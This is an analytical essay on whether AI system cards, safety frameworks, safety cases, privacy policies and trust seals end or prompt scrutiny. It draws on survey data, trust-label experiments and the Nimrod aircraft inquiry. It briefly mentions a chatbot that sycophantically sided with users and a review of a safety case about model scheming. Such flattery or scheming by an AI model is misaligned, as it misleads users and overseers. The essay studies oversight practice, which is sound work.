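# When published safety documentation closes inquiry rather than opening it

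## What safety documents are and how they could end or start an inquiry

In artificial intelligence, safety documentation is a developer's written account of how it tested a system, what the tests found and why it considers the system fit for release. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, now publish such documents with most major releases. Other fields have had equivalents for much longer. Websites post privacy policies, operators of aircraft and industrial plants write safety cases, and software vendors give customers certificates about security.

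People who favour publication expect outsiders to read these documents, find the weak points and press the author about them. Sceptics suspect that people often treat the matter as settled once a document exists. A document closes inquiry if it causes readers, authors or officials to stop asking questions they would otherwise have asked. It opens inquiry if it prompts or enables a question, test or correction that would not have come without it.

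### The documents

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card. It proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model attach a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, unsuitable uses, test data and test results. Researchers had been finding systematic errors in commercial systems only after the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition failed to detect her own face, and she and other researchers later demonstrated disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A model card therefore breaks its results down by group and by combinations of groups. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a smile detector, whose "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

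Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards to start conversations. They hoped the cards would help regulators with "questions to ask of a model" and help people affected by a model pursue remedies, and their template has a line for where to send questions or comments. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading cards. They recommended using third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

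A model card describes one model, and most products contain several. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave this as the reason for a second kind of document, the system card. The same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and help choose what people see in another, and a card for the classifier alone would not show that difference. Meta's pilot explained how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed, and the company hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand it. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data.

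A year later, OpenAI used the name for a document about a model's risks, the system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card credits both earlier formats as inspiration. More than 50 experts had probed the model in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons, and OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "motivate further work in safety measurement, mitigation, and assurance". Anthropic now publishes a system card with each model release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in it, and outside evaluators contributed some. Companies don't all use the same names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) noted that Google puts comparable material into what it calls model cards.

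A developer publishes a safety framework before any particular model, setting out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has one threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to make novel ones. Anthropic then reports in each system card whether it thinks the new model has crossed either threshold. The same company therefore sets the thresholds, tests its models against them and reports the results. A separate compliance framework describes how Anthropic meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

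Unlike a card, a safety case is built around an argument. The author claims that a system is safe enough for a stated use, splits that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reader can challenge a particular step. A risk report also contains an argument, but it covers a developer's models together and is published on its own schedule. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers all its models as of July 15, and each later system card records how the new model changes that assessment. An attestation is a much shorter, signed statement by an organisation or its auditor that stated controls are in place. Buyers often receive it instead of the underlying evidence.

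| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who is meant to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Nobody by default; readers may rerun the tests | Engineers, buyers, policymakers, people the model affects |
| System card | The company that deploys the system | Its own staff, with invited testers on some parts | Researchers, customers, regulators; in Meta's version, ordinary users |
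| Safety framework | The developer | Its own management, and regulators where a law applies | Staff who decide on releases, regulators, the public |
| Safety case | The developer, manufacturer or operator | A regulator or independent assessor, in industries that require one | Whoever must approve the system |
| Risk report | The developer | Its own staff, sometimes a named outside reviewer | Policymakers, safety researchers, the public |
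| Attestation | The organisation or an auditor it pays | The auditor, if there is one | Buyers, business partners, officials |

### Four ways to close an inquiry

A safety document can reassure people who haven't read it. A school might buy a tutoring model because it comes with a model card, without opening the card and seeing that it lists children as an unsuitable group of users. Many people treat privacy policies the same way. This is more likely when the document is long. The reviewer who wrote *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for the forum LessWrong reads these cards regularly, but admitted to skipping parts of one that ran to 319 pages. Even people who read the documents may conclude too much from them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that the public may interpret tests run before release as assurances of safety, when they are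 only early indicators of how a model may affect people.

Writing the document can also replace the analysis. A team might spend its last two weeks before launch filling in the risk template and never run the test whose result belongs on the first page. The team has then stopped inquiring, but an outside reader sees only a finished document. Mitchell and colleagues expected that having to report results by group would instead push developers to look for problems. Their second sample card covers a tool that scores comments for toxicity, whose first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". They suggest that a routine card might have helped the team find such faults earlier. That is a plausible guess about one product, and whether it holds elsewhere depends on whether the team runs the tests or only fills in the card.

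Safety documents can also end an inquiry when an official or buyer only has to confirm that they exist. For example, a clerk filling in a procurement form writes "yes" to confirm that the vendor has a system card, then moves on to price. The clerk may not be misled about the card's quality, since the form doesn't require anyone to assess it. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for a related practice, in which an organisation cites a weak or ill-defined audit as proof of accountability.

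The fourth way is through a document's scope, which can settle which questions count. This is harder to notice because everyone involved may be reading carefully. Suppose a benefits office publishes the accuracy of its screening tool by age and sex, and the public argues about those figures, but nobody asks whether a claimant can appeal. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, where a footnote to the system card's list of risk categories says that such a list favours some perspectives and that admitting this does not prevent the effect. The card also left custom fine-tuning and image capabilities out of scope.

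Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, looked for this effect in the Canadian government's first federal register of AI systems, published in November 2025. They coded all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Each entry has fields such as capabilities, data sources, primary users and vendor. They found that the register leaves out the discretion officials exercise, the training they need and how they handle uncertain outputs. They argue that it therefore presents AI as reliable equipment, when some of it helps to make decisions that people might want to contest, and they call the result "visibility without contestability".

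The study is good evidence of what the register leaves out, but weaker evidence that anyone stopped asking questions, because the researchers analysed the entries and not the people who consult them. Their own criticism began with the published dataset, so the register led to at least one inquiry.

### The case for disclosure, and its gaps

That last point leads to the opposite hypothesis, that outsiders cannot question what a developer never disclosed. This is the premise of the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill. Developers were disclosing little at the time. A 2024 index of 14 major developers, cited in the report, gave them average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

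Bommasani and colleagues address the charge of "transparency washing", a futile pursuit of transparency that brings no substantive change. They accept that disclosure alone neither guarantees accountability nor repairs harm. But they argue that, if clear standards apply, public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because governments, journalists, civil society and academics can work on the same information. They add that somebody should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. Elsewhere in the report, they ask for more than publication. Many companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 calling for legal protection for such work. Without that protection, a person who doubts a published test result may be banned for checking it.

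This is a reasonable answer, but it lists conditions under which transparency should work, and the report itself says that the effects of transparency are diffuse and often hard to measure. It also addresses only the milder criticism, that disclosure leaves scrutiny unchanged. The more serious criticism is that disclosure reduces scrutiny by closing inquiry. A plan for using the information helps only if people still believe there is something to find out.

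*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how disclosure fails. The Stanford group behind it includes Bommasani, so the criticism comes from people who want transparency to succeed. They studied laws that make developers publish information about training data, chiefly California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, and identified three gaps.

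The specification gap is the gap between a policy's goal and the disclosures it requires. If a policy is meant to let people find out whether a model's training data included their own personal information, a general statement that the data contained personal information does not help them. They would need to be able to query the dataset, which no current policy requires.

The enforcement gap arises when companies have a duty to disclose information but nothing makes them do so accurately. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency stopped using random sampling to check labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading ones. AB 2013 looks no stronger,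 since it names no agency to enforce it and the state law that would probably apply carries penalties of at most $2,500 per violation.

The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is relevant and true. Readers may not understand it, as with the 50 different forms that borrowers face in federal home loans. They may have no better product to switch to. Or companies may comply in ways that defeat the rule's purpose. After a new labelling law covered sesame, producers listed it in more foods because over-reporting an allergen carried less risk of a penalty. The paper recommends writing for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a complicated disclosure into something the public can act on.

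All of this concerns training data, which is very hard to work out from a model's behaviour. Safety tests are easier to check, because an outsider can rerun some of the tests in a system card on the released model. The enforcement gap is narrower for those tests, but it stays wide where the developer tested something outsiders cannot get. Anthropic, for instance, ran part of its weapons testing on an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, which was sensible because the ordinary version refuses many of the questions.

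### Signs of an open inquiry

Four signs would show that a document had opened an inquiry, whether it is a privacy policy or a system card:

- Someone outside asks a question that they could not have asked, or would not have thought of, without the document.
- An outsider finds an error or an omission in it.
- The author changes the document, or better, the system.
- The author bears a consequence, such as a fine, a lost contract or a delayed release.

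Questions about a safety document carry less weight than changes to it, because the author can simply ignore a question. Changes also vary in importance, as the changelog at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows. Two days after publication, the company corrected the model's name on several figures, fixed a mistake about the setting at which the model did best on one test, and standardised the card's spelling. Another entry, about how the card had first described a set of safeguards, is more serious. Such corrections matter most when someone outside the company prompted them and when they alter a conclusion about risk.

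The absence of these signs is much harder to interpret. A question that nobody asked leaves no record, and silence after publication may also mean that the document is accurate or that the system never interested anyone. In nearly all known failures, somebody reopened the matter after an accident, a leak or a lawsuit, so a collection of them will overstate how often scrutiny eventually comes. It may also make safety documents look worse than they are, because nobody investigates the paperwork behind a system that worked.

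Some kinds of evidence suffer less from this. A researcher can count every document that a rule required, including those that were never published. Official investigators can question the authors about what they examined and assumed. An experiment that shows a document to some people and withholds it from others comes closest to the relevant comparison, although it usually measures what people say in a survey rather than what a regulator or buyer does at work.

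## Privacy policies and trust seals: how readers treat a document they have not read

A privacy policy is a legal document that describes what a company does with its users' data. Despite the name, a company can state in its policy that it sells the data, and many do. Since 2003, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication have been asking Americans what they think it means when a website has a privacy policy.

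### What people think a privacy policy promises

*Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together survey results up to 2015. The 2015 survey asked respondents whether it was true or false that a website with a privacy policy "will not share my information with other websites or companies without my permission". Of those who gave an answer, 63% wrongly chose "true".

The wording changed over the years. The first two surveys left out the phrase about permission, and the 2003 survey asked people whether they agreed instead of offering true or false. Pew Research Center's *Half of online Americans don't know what a privacy policy is* reports a 2014 poll that used a stricter statement. The latest Annenberg survey went back to the 2015 wording. It was conducted in 2022, and Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) published it in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use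 of Their Data*. The percentages below leave out people who skipped the question or said they didn't know.

| Survey | What a privacy policy supposedly means | People who answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg 2003 | The site won't share my information with others | 1,155 | 59% |
| Annenberg 2005 | The site won't share my information with others | 1,257 | 71% |
| Annenberg 2009 | The site can't share it unless I give permission | 842 | 73% |
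| Annenberg 2012 | The site can't share it unless I give permission | 1,228 | 65% |
| Pew 2014 | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 1,034 | 54% |
| Annenberg 2015 | The site won't share it without my permission | 1,399 | 63% |
| Annenberg 2022 | The site won't share it without my permission | about 1,550 | about 43% |

The published headline figures differ from some of these. Pew reported 52%, because it kept the 3% who gave no answer in the total. The 2023 report gives 56%, which combines the 33% of its 2,014 respondents who answered "true" with the 23% who said they didn't know. People who say they don't know have not mistaken the policy for protection, so 56% overstates how common that mistake is. The error has become less common on the older measure, although some of the fall may come from the switch from telephone interviews to a mostly online survey.

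Joseph Turow, who has led the Annenberg surveys, told Pew that many people look only at the label and that "privacy policy" sounds like a promise of privacy. Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, tested a similar idea in *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa* (2015). Martin gave people short descriptions of online tracking with varying details and asked them to rate either how well each met their expectations of privacy or how well it complied with the site's privacy notice. Respondents credited the notice with stronger protections than it contained, and the details that mattered most to their own expectations also shaped their view of what the notice allowed. A person who reads their own expectations into a notice has no reason to ask about a missing protection, because they assume it is there. Rao and colleagues (2016), who studied similar mismatches with 240 participants, suggest a short notice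 covering only the practices people would not expect.

It is harder to show that the mistake makes people stop asking questions. In both 2009 and 2012, 62% of those who misunderstood the label agreed that existing laws and practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well. Among people who understood it, 44% agreed in 2009 and 40% in 2012. The gap is consistent with the label making people less interested in new rules, but trusting people might also be more inclined both to misunderstand the label and to believe that existing protections are adequate.

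Only 14% of respondents in 2022 believed that companies would use their data with their best interests in mind, and 79% thought it urgent for Congress to regulate. The researchers classed 74% as "resigned", meaning they wanted control over their data but had come to believe they had little. The figure was 58% in 2015, according to Reissman's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*. Turow and his co-authors also cite an estimate that reading every policy would take the average user 25 days a year. Many people may therefore leave privacy policies unopened because they expect no benefit from reading them, and a clearer document would do little for someone who thinks that nothing can change.

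Showing people a privacy notice can make them warier. A researcher interviewed in Fisher College of Business' *Online privacy notices* describes a field study at a financial services firm, where prominently displaying detailed privacy protections significantly reduced enrolment. The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) reports that adding signs of goodwill to a notice's text weakened its negative effect on interest in buying. Such wording could win back customers without any change in how the firm handles their data.

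### Seals that attracted worse websites

Some websites also display a trust seal, a logo from an organisation that certifies their conduct. The site pays the certifier and puts the logo on its registration or checkout page. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, so its seal showed only that the site had one.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a fresh email address into each form to see how much junk mail followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Edelman applied these ratings to about half a million of the most popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without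 one. The gap remained after controls for traffic and type of site, and also among sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

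If a certifier checks little, a bad site can get the seal as easily as a good one and may have more to gain from it, a problem economists call adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it earned a fee for each site it certified but nothing for those it refused. Edelman suggests that such a seal can survive because users learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. TRUSTe's membership fits that account, since none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. However, Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to apply recent ones to the old membership lists.

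A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few failures the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, but it later closed its privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites wanted to join.

TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a database error had put a third on its customer list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The objection about privacy is fair, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But a harsh rating system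 would also fail more of the uncertified sites, so harshness alone does not explain why the certified ones did worse.

Edelman measured the websites, not their visitors, and the evidence that visitors cared about the seal is indirect. Hundreds of firms paid for it year after year, and one credited it with an increase in registrations, in a case study that TRUSTe used as marketing.

### Experiments on explanations and AI labels

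Psychologists call an explanation that contains no information "placebic". The term comes from a 1978 paper by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the favour was small, people agreed about as readily if the reason given was "because I have to make copies" as if it was a real reason. The empty reason stopped working when the favour was bigger.

Researchers have since tested placebic, or empty, explanations with AI systems, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several results. In a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations changed users' trust as much as real ones did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when they saw a placebic explanation than when they saw none. Two further studies found an effect only when people thought a human had written the explanation or made the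 decision. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), however, found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition and lowered it for the most accurate classifier.

Certification labels are closer to the documents that AI developers publish. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, from 0 to 100, before and after seeing a label awarded following an independent audit. For high-stakes uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the system from 53 to 61. The gains for low-stakes uses such as music recommendations were smaller, at 7 and 5 points. The standardised effects were small to medium (Hedges' *g* of 0.27 to 0.51). Because the same people gave both ratings,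 some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In separate interviews, some participants warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem by showing the label to some people and withholding it from others. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people in the UK, it raised two measures of trust by about 0.8 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use the system by 0.55. The label worked about equally well for high and low stakes, which is worrying if people ought to ask more when more depends on the answer. But the researchers told the comparison group that their system "has not received a certification label". Part of the difference may therefore reflect suspicion of the unlabelled system. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted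 an unlabelled one less.

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing up to €100,000 of an inheritance. One group had an automated adviser with no quality assurance, a second had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, a third had one that was mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser. Average trust in the three automated advisers was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, and average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000. Neither set of differences was statistically significant.

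The wording of the descriptions may explain some of the disagreement. Tausch and colleagues warned in theirs that the certificate did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, whereas the description in *Beyond Black Boxes* said that a panel of experts had verified the system against set criteria. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions another explanation, that labels help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy and do little when they find it very trustworthy or very untrustworthy. The studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause.

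One outcome did change in the investment experiment. People rated their own understanding of how the adviser worked at 2.95 out of 5 with no quality assurance, 3.16 with the certificate and 3.30 with the proof, a modest but statistically significant overall difference (η² = 0.038). The researchers did not test whether people actually understood it better. If they didn't, the label had only made them feel informed, which could plausibly lead them to stop asking questions even when their trust stays the same. The researchers did not measure whether people asked fewer questions.

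Most of these studies also measured opinions or imagined choices, and people's real behaviour may change less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to side with them. Labels disclosing this tendency lowered trust slightly (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) but had limited effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. An experiment on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, measured downloads instead.

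### Readers who look for a living

A person signing up for a shopping site has a few seconds and no way to negotiate. Journalists, regulators and researchers have more time, know that a privacy policy can disclose practices that users would object to, and can act on what they find. The survey results are therefore weak evidence of whether these readers would make the same mistake.

Regulators and journalists sometimes leave a document unexamined. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seal programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. The agency treated the seals as a reason to hold back, though nobody can know whether it would have pushed for stronger rules without them. TRUSTe's later record gave little cause for confidence. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it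 received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change anything. Turow, Hennessy and Draper also observed, from anecdotal evidence, that journalists who wrote about privacy rarely discussed privacy policies.

But the same documents helped people who decided to investigate. The FTC based much of its privacy enforcement on the promises companies made in their policies. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to. In January 2021 the *Washington Post* spot-checked some of the short privacy labels Apple had introduced for apps and found inaccuracies. Edelman could compare certified and uncertified sites only because the certifiers published their membership lists. After a draft of his study circulated,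 TRUSTe updated a list of complaint reports that it had neglected since June 2004.

Martin's finding probably applies to specialists better than the survey results do. An AI researcher knows that a system card is not a guarantee, but may still assume that the developer ran an obvious test because any competent team would have, and never check whether the card reports it. Specialists are also short of time and may rely on an issuer's reputation, as the participants who trusted a seal's issuer did. Corporate buyers fall between shoppers and specialists. They have the power to ask a vendor for evidence, but a buyer who accepts a SOC 2 report (an auditor's account of a company's security controls) without opening it is in much the same position as a shopper looking at a trust seal.

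## The Nimrod safety case: a document that took the place of analysis

The people who accepted the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft were better placed to challenge it than any shopper or corporate buyer, because they knew the engineering, had a duty to check the document and could have sent it back. Some of them signed it without reading it. In September 2006, a fire of a kind that the safety case had listed as a "tolerable" risk destroyed one of the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board.

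Much of this is on record because Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, spent two years investigating for the Defence Secretary. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), singles out ten people for criticism and calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the summary.

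### Who wrote the safety case

The lost aircraft, XV230, was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in 1969. The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. Its makers created a fire risk low in the fuselage in three stages, which together allowed fuel to reach a pipe at around 400 degrees. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe for hot air from the engines, which passed through a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

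Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that managed the Nimrod, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

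### How the fire risk became "tolerable"

The safety case got basic facts about the aircraft wrong. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, describes the errors that mattered most.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the affected zone | A detection and suppression system | Neither existed there |
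| Use of the cross-feed duct | Only during engine start | Routinely throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Insulation on the hot pipes | Kept their surfaces cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| Leaks from fuel couplings, the joints between pipes | Once in a million flying hours | About 30 a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |
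| Fuel escaping from a valve just ahead of the bay | Not identified as a danger to the bay | Known from earlier flights to happen during refuelling, with fuel running back into the fuselage |

Several of these errors gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire. They implied that the duct could not ignite fuel in flight because it was hot only on the ground, and that the suppression system would put out any such fire. Anyone who flew or maintained a Nimrod could have corrected the statement about the duct, but the staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed.

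The safety case listed the danger that the duct would start a fire as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems never properly assessed it. H73 was among both the 40% of hazards that the company left "Open", meaning unresolved, and the 30% it left "Unclassified". For many of these hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

According to the executive summary, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative and later approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and had put a relatively junior person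 in charge of the task.

The team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader, Air Commodore George Baber, later told the inquest that the assessment contained mistakes. According to Army Technology, he also testified that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

Three organisations had now approved the document, which made it look much better checked than it was. Suppose three reviewers each miss a given error one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if two of them sign because they trust the first, it will still get through one time in ten. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had "outsourced its thinking", and QinetiQ, which should have noticed, had relied on BAE Systems too.

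Another chance to look again came in November 2004, when the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, four months before the project team finished the safety case. Haddon-Cave wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### The fire and the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 XV230 refuelled from a tanker during a mission over Helmand province. Soon afterwards the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. Haddon-Cave (2013) said in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew never had a chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the fuselage they could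 not reach.

An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that the hot duct had ignited fuel in the dry bay. Haddon-Cave agreed and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking coupling as the next most likely source. BAE Systems replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, but British and American air safety investigators confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

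If the fuel did overflow, every part of the aircraft may have been working as designed. An inspection for broken parts would then have found nothing. Finding the hazard required analysing how the refuelling system and the hot duct could interact, which was the purpose of the safety case.

Nobody did, according to Haddon-Cave, mainly because everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod, having flown successfully for 30 years, was "safe anyway". People who believe this will see a safety case as a way of writing down what they already know. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the work as a search for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe, with no new analysis of where it might not be.

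The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet was ageing, the MOD kept postponing its retirement, and from the late 1990s the RAF used it more heavily. It had also survived many fuel leaks, so people came to see leaks as normal. Meanwhile, the MOD was cutting costs and reorganising. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

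This complacency predated the safety case, since fuel leaks had failed to raise the alarm in the 1970s and 1980s. The 2002 regulations gave the MOD a reason to examine an old design afresh, but the finished document met the requirement without that examination. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's and QinetiQ's representatives "were lulled into a false sense of security". This is more direct evidence of a document closing an inquiry than the surveys of website users provide, because he could establish what these people had read and what they did next. He also judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. That is harder to prove, but the hazard was already on the list and the Nimrod's own crews could have spotted the errors.

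### Twelve faults and a new name

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally, and listed twelve. The safety cases were too long and obscurely written. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and the work cost far more than the risks justified. Project teams routinely outsourced it to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had little or no say. Safety cases for older aircraft drew on decades-old design paperwork and left out the effects of age.

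The remaining faults concern how people used the documents. Organisations produced many of them only to comply with a rule. They set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. Once complete, the safety case went unused. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

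He recommended that the MOD keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. Each aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The documents should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite" (SHAPED). He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to show that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

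The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations. Atherton (2014) lists the four it rejected, including the new name. The biggest change was the creation in April 2010 of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator with about 250 staff.

The Military Aviation Authority still defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, so authors still start from the conclusion that worried Haddon-Cave. But its manual makes the operator responsible for managing the risks and has a chapter on the errors in the Nimrod safety case and the twelve faults Haddon-Cave listed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the faults in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

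Practice changed less than the rules did. According to the manual, the regulator commissioned new research, completed in October 2016, partly because safety cases were too often just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting it to the claim. The regulator's audits had found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases.

### Whether the format is to blame

In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, but warned that they can become a "comfort blanket". Because a safety case spells out its claims, a reader of the Nimrod safety case could have asked a pilot when the duct was hot and discovered that one claim was false. A certificate of airworthiness alone would have contained nothing so easy to test. After 14 people had died, the written claims also helped Haddon-Cave show exactly where the analysis had gone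 wrong.

On this view, the failure lay in how the safety case method was used. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, observed that safety cases need a skilled critic as well as a skilled writer, and that organisations often overlook the critic.

The same bad practice keeps recurring, which weakens this defence. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard by 2001 that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Accident inquiries don't cover the safety cases that worked, but these two suggest that organisations tend to treat safety cases as paperwork unless somebody has the job of preventing it.

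### Motivated reasoning and AI safety cases

Researchers who want AI developers to write safety cases have raised the same problem. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe writing one as an example of motivated reasoning, in which a person's motives influence how they weigh evidence. A developer assessing its own system may try to show that it is safe rather than find out whether it is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same concern. Even an honest team might, for example, test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks with a task that happens to be unusually hard, then take the model's failure as proof that it lacks the ability.

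Barrett and colleagues propose to set an opposing motive against this one, much as a court hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The process has several stages:

- The organisation puts together a writing team with varied expertise.
- The team looks for weaknesses in its own argument. It uses a checklist of common biases and holds a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason would be.
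- Colleagues who did not help to write the safety case search it for further flaws.
- Outside reviewers do the same.

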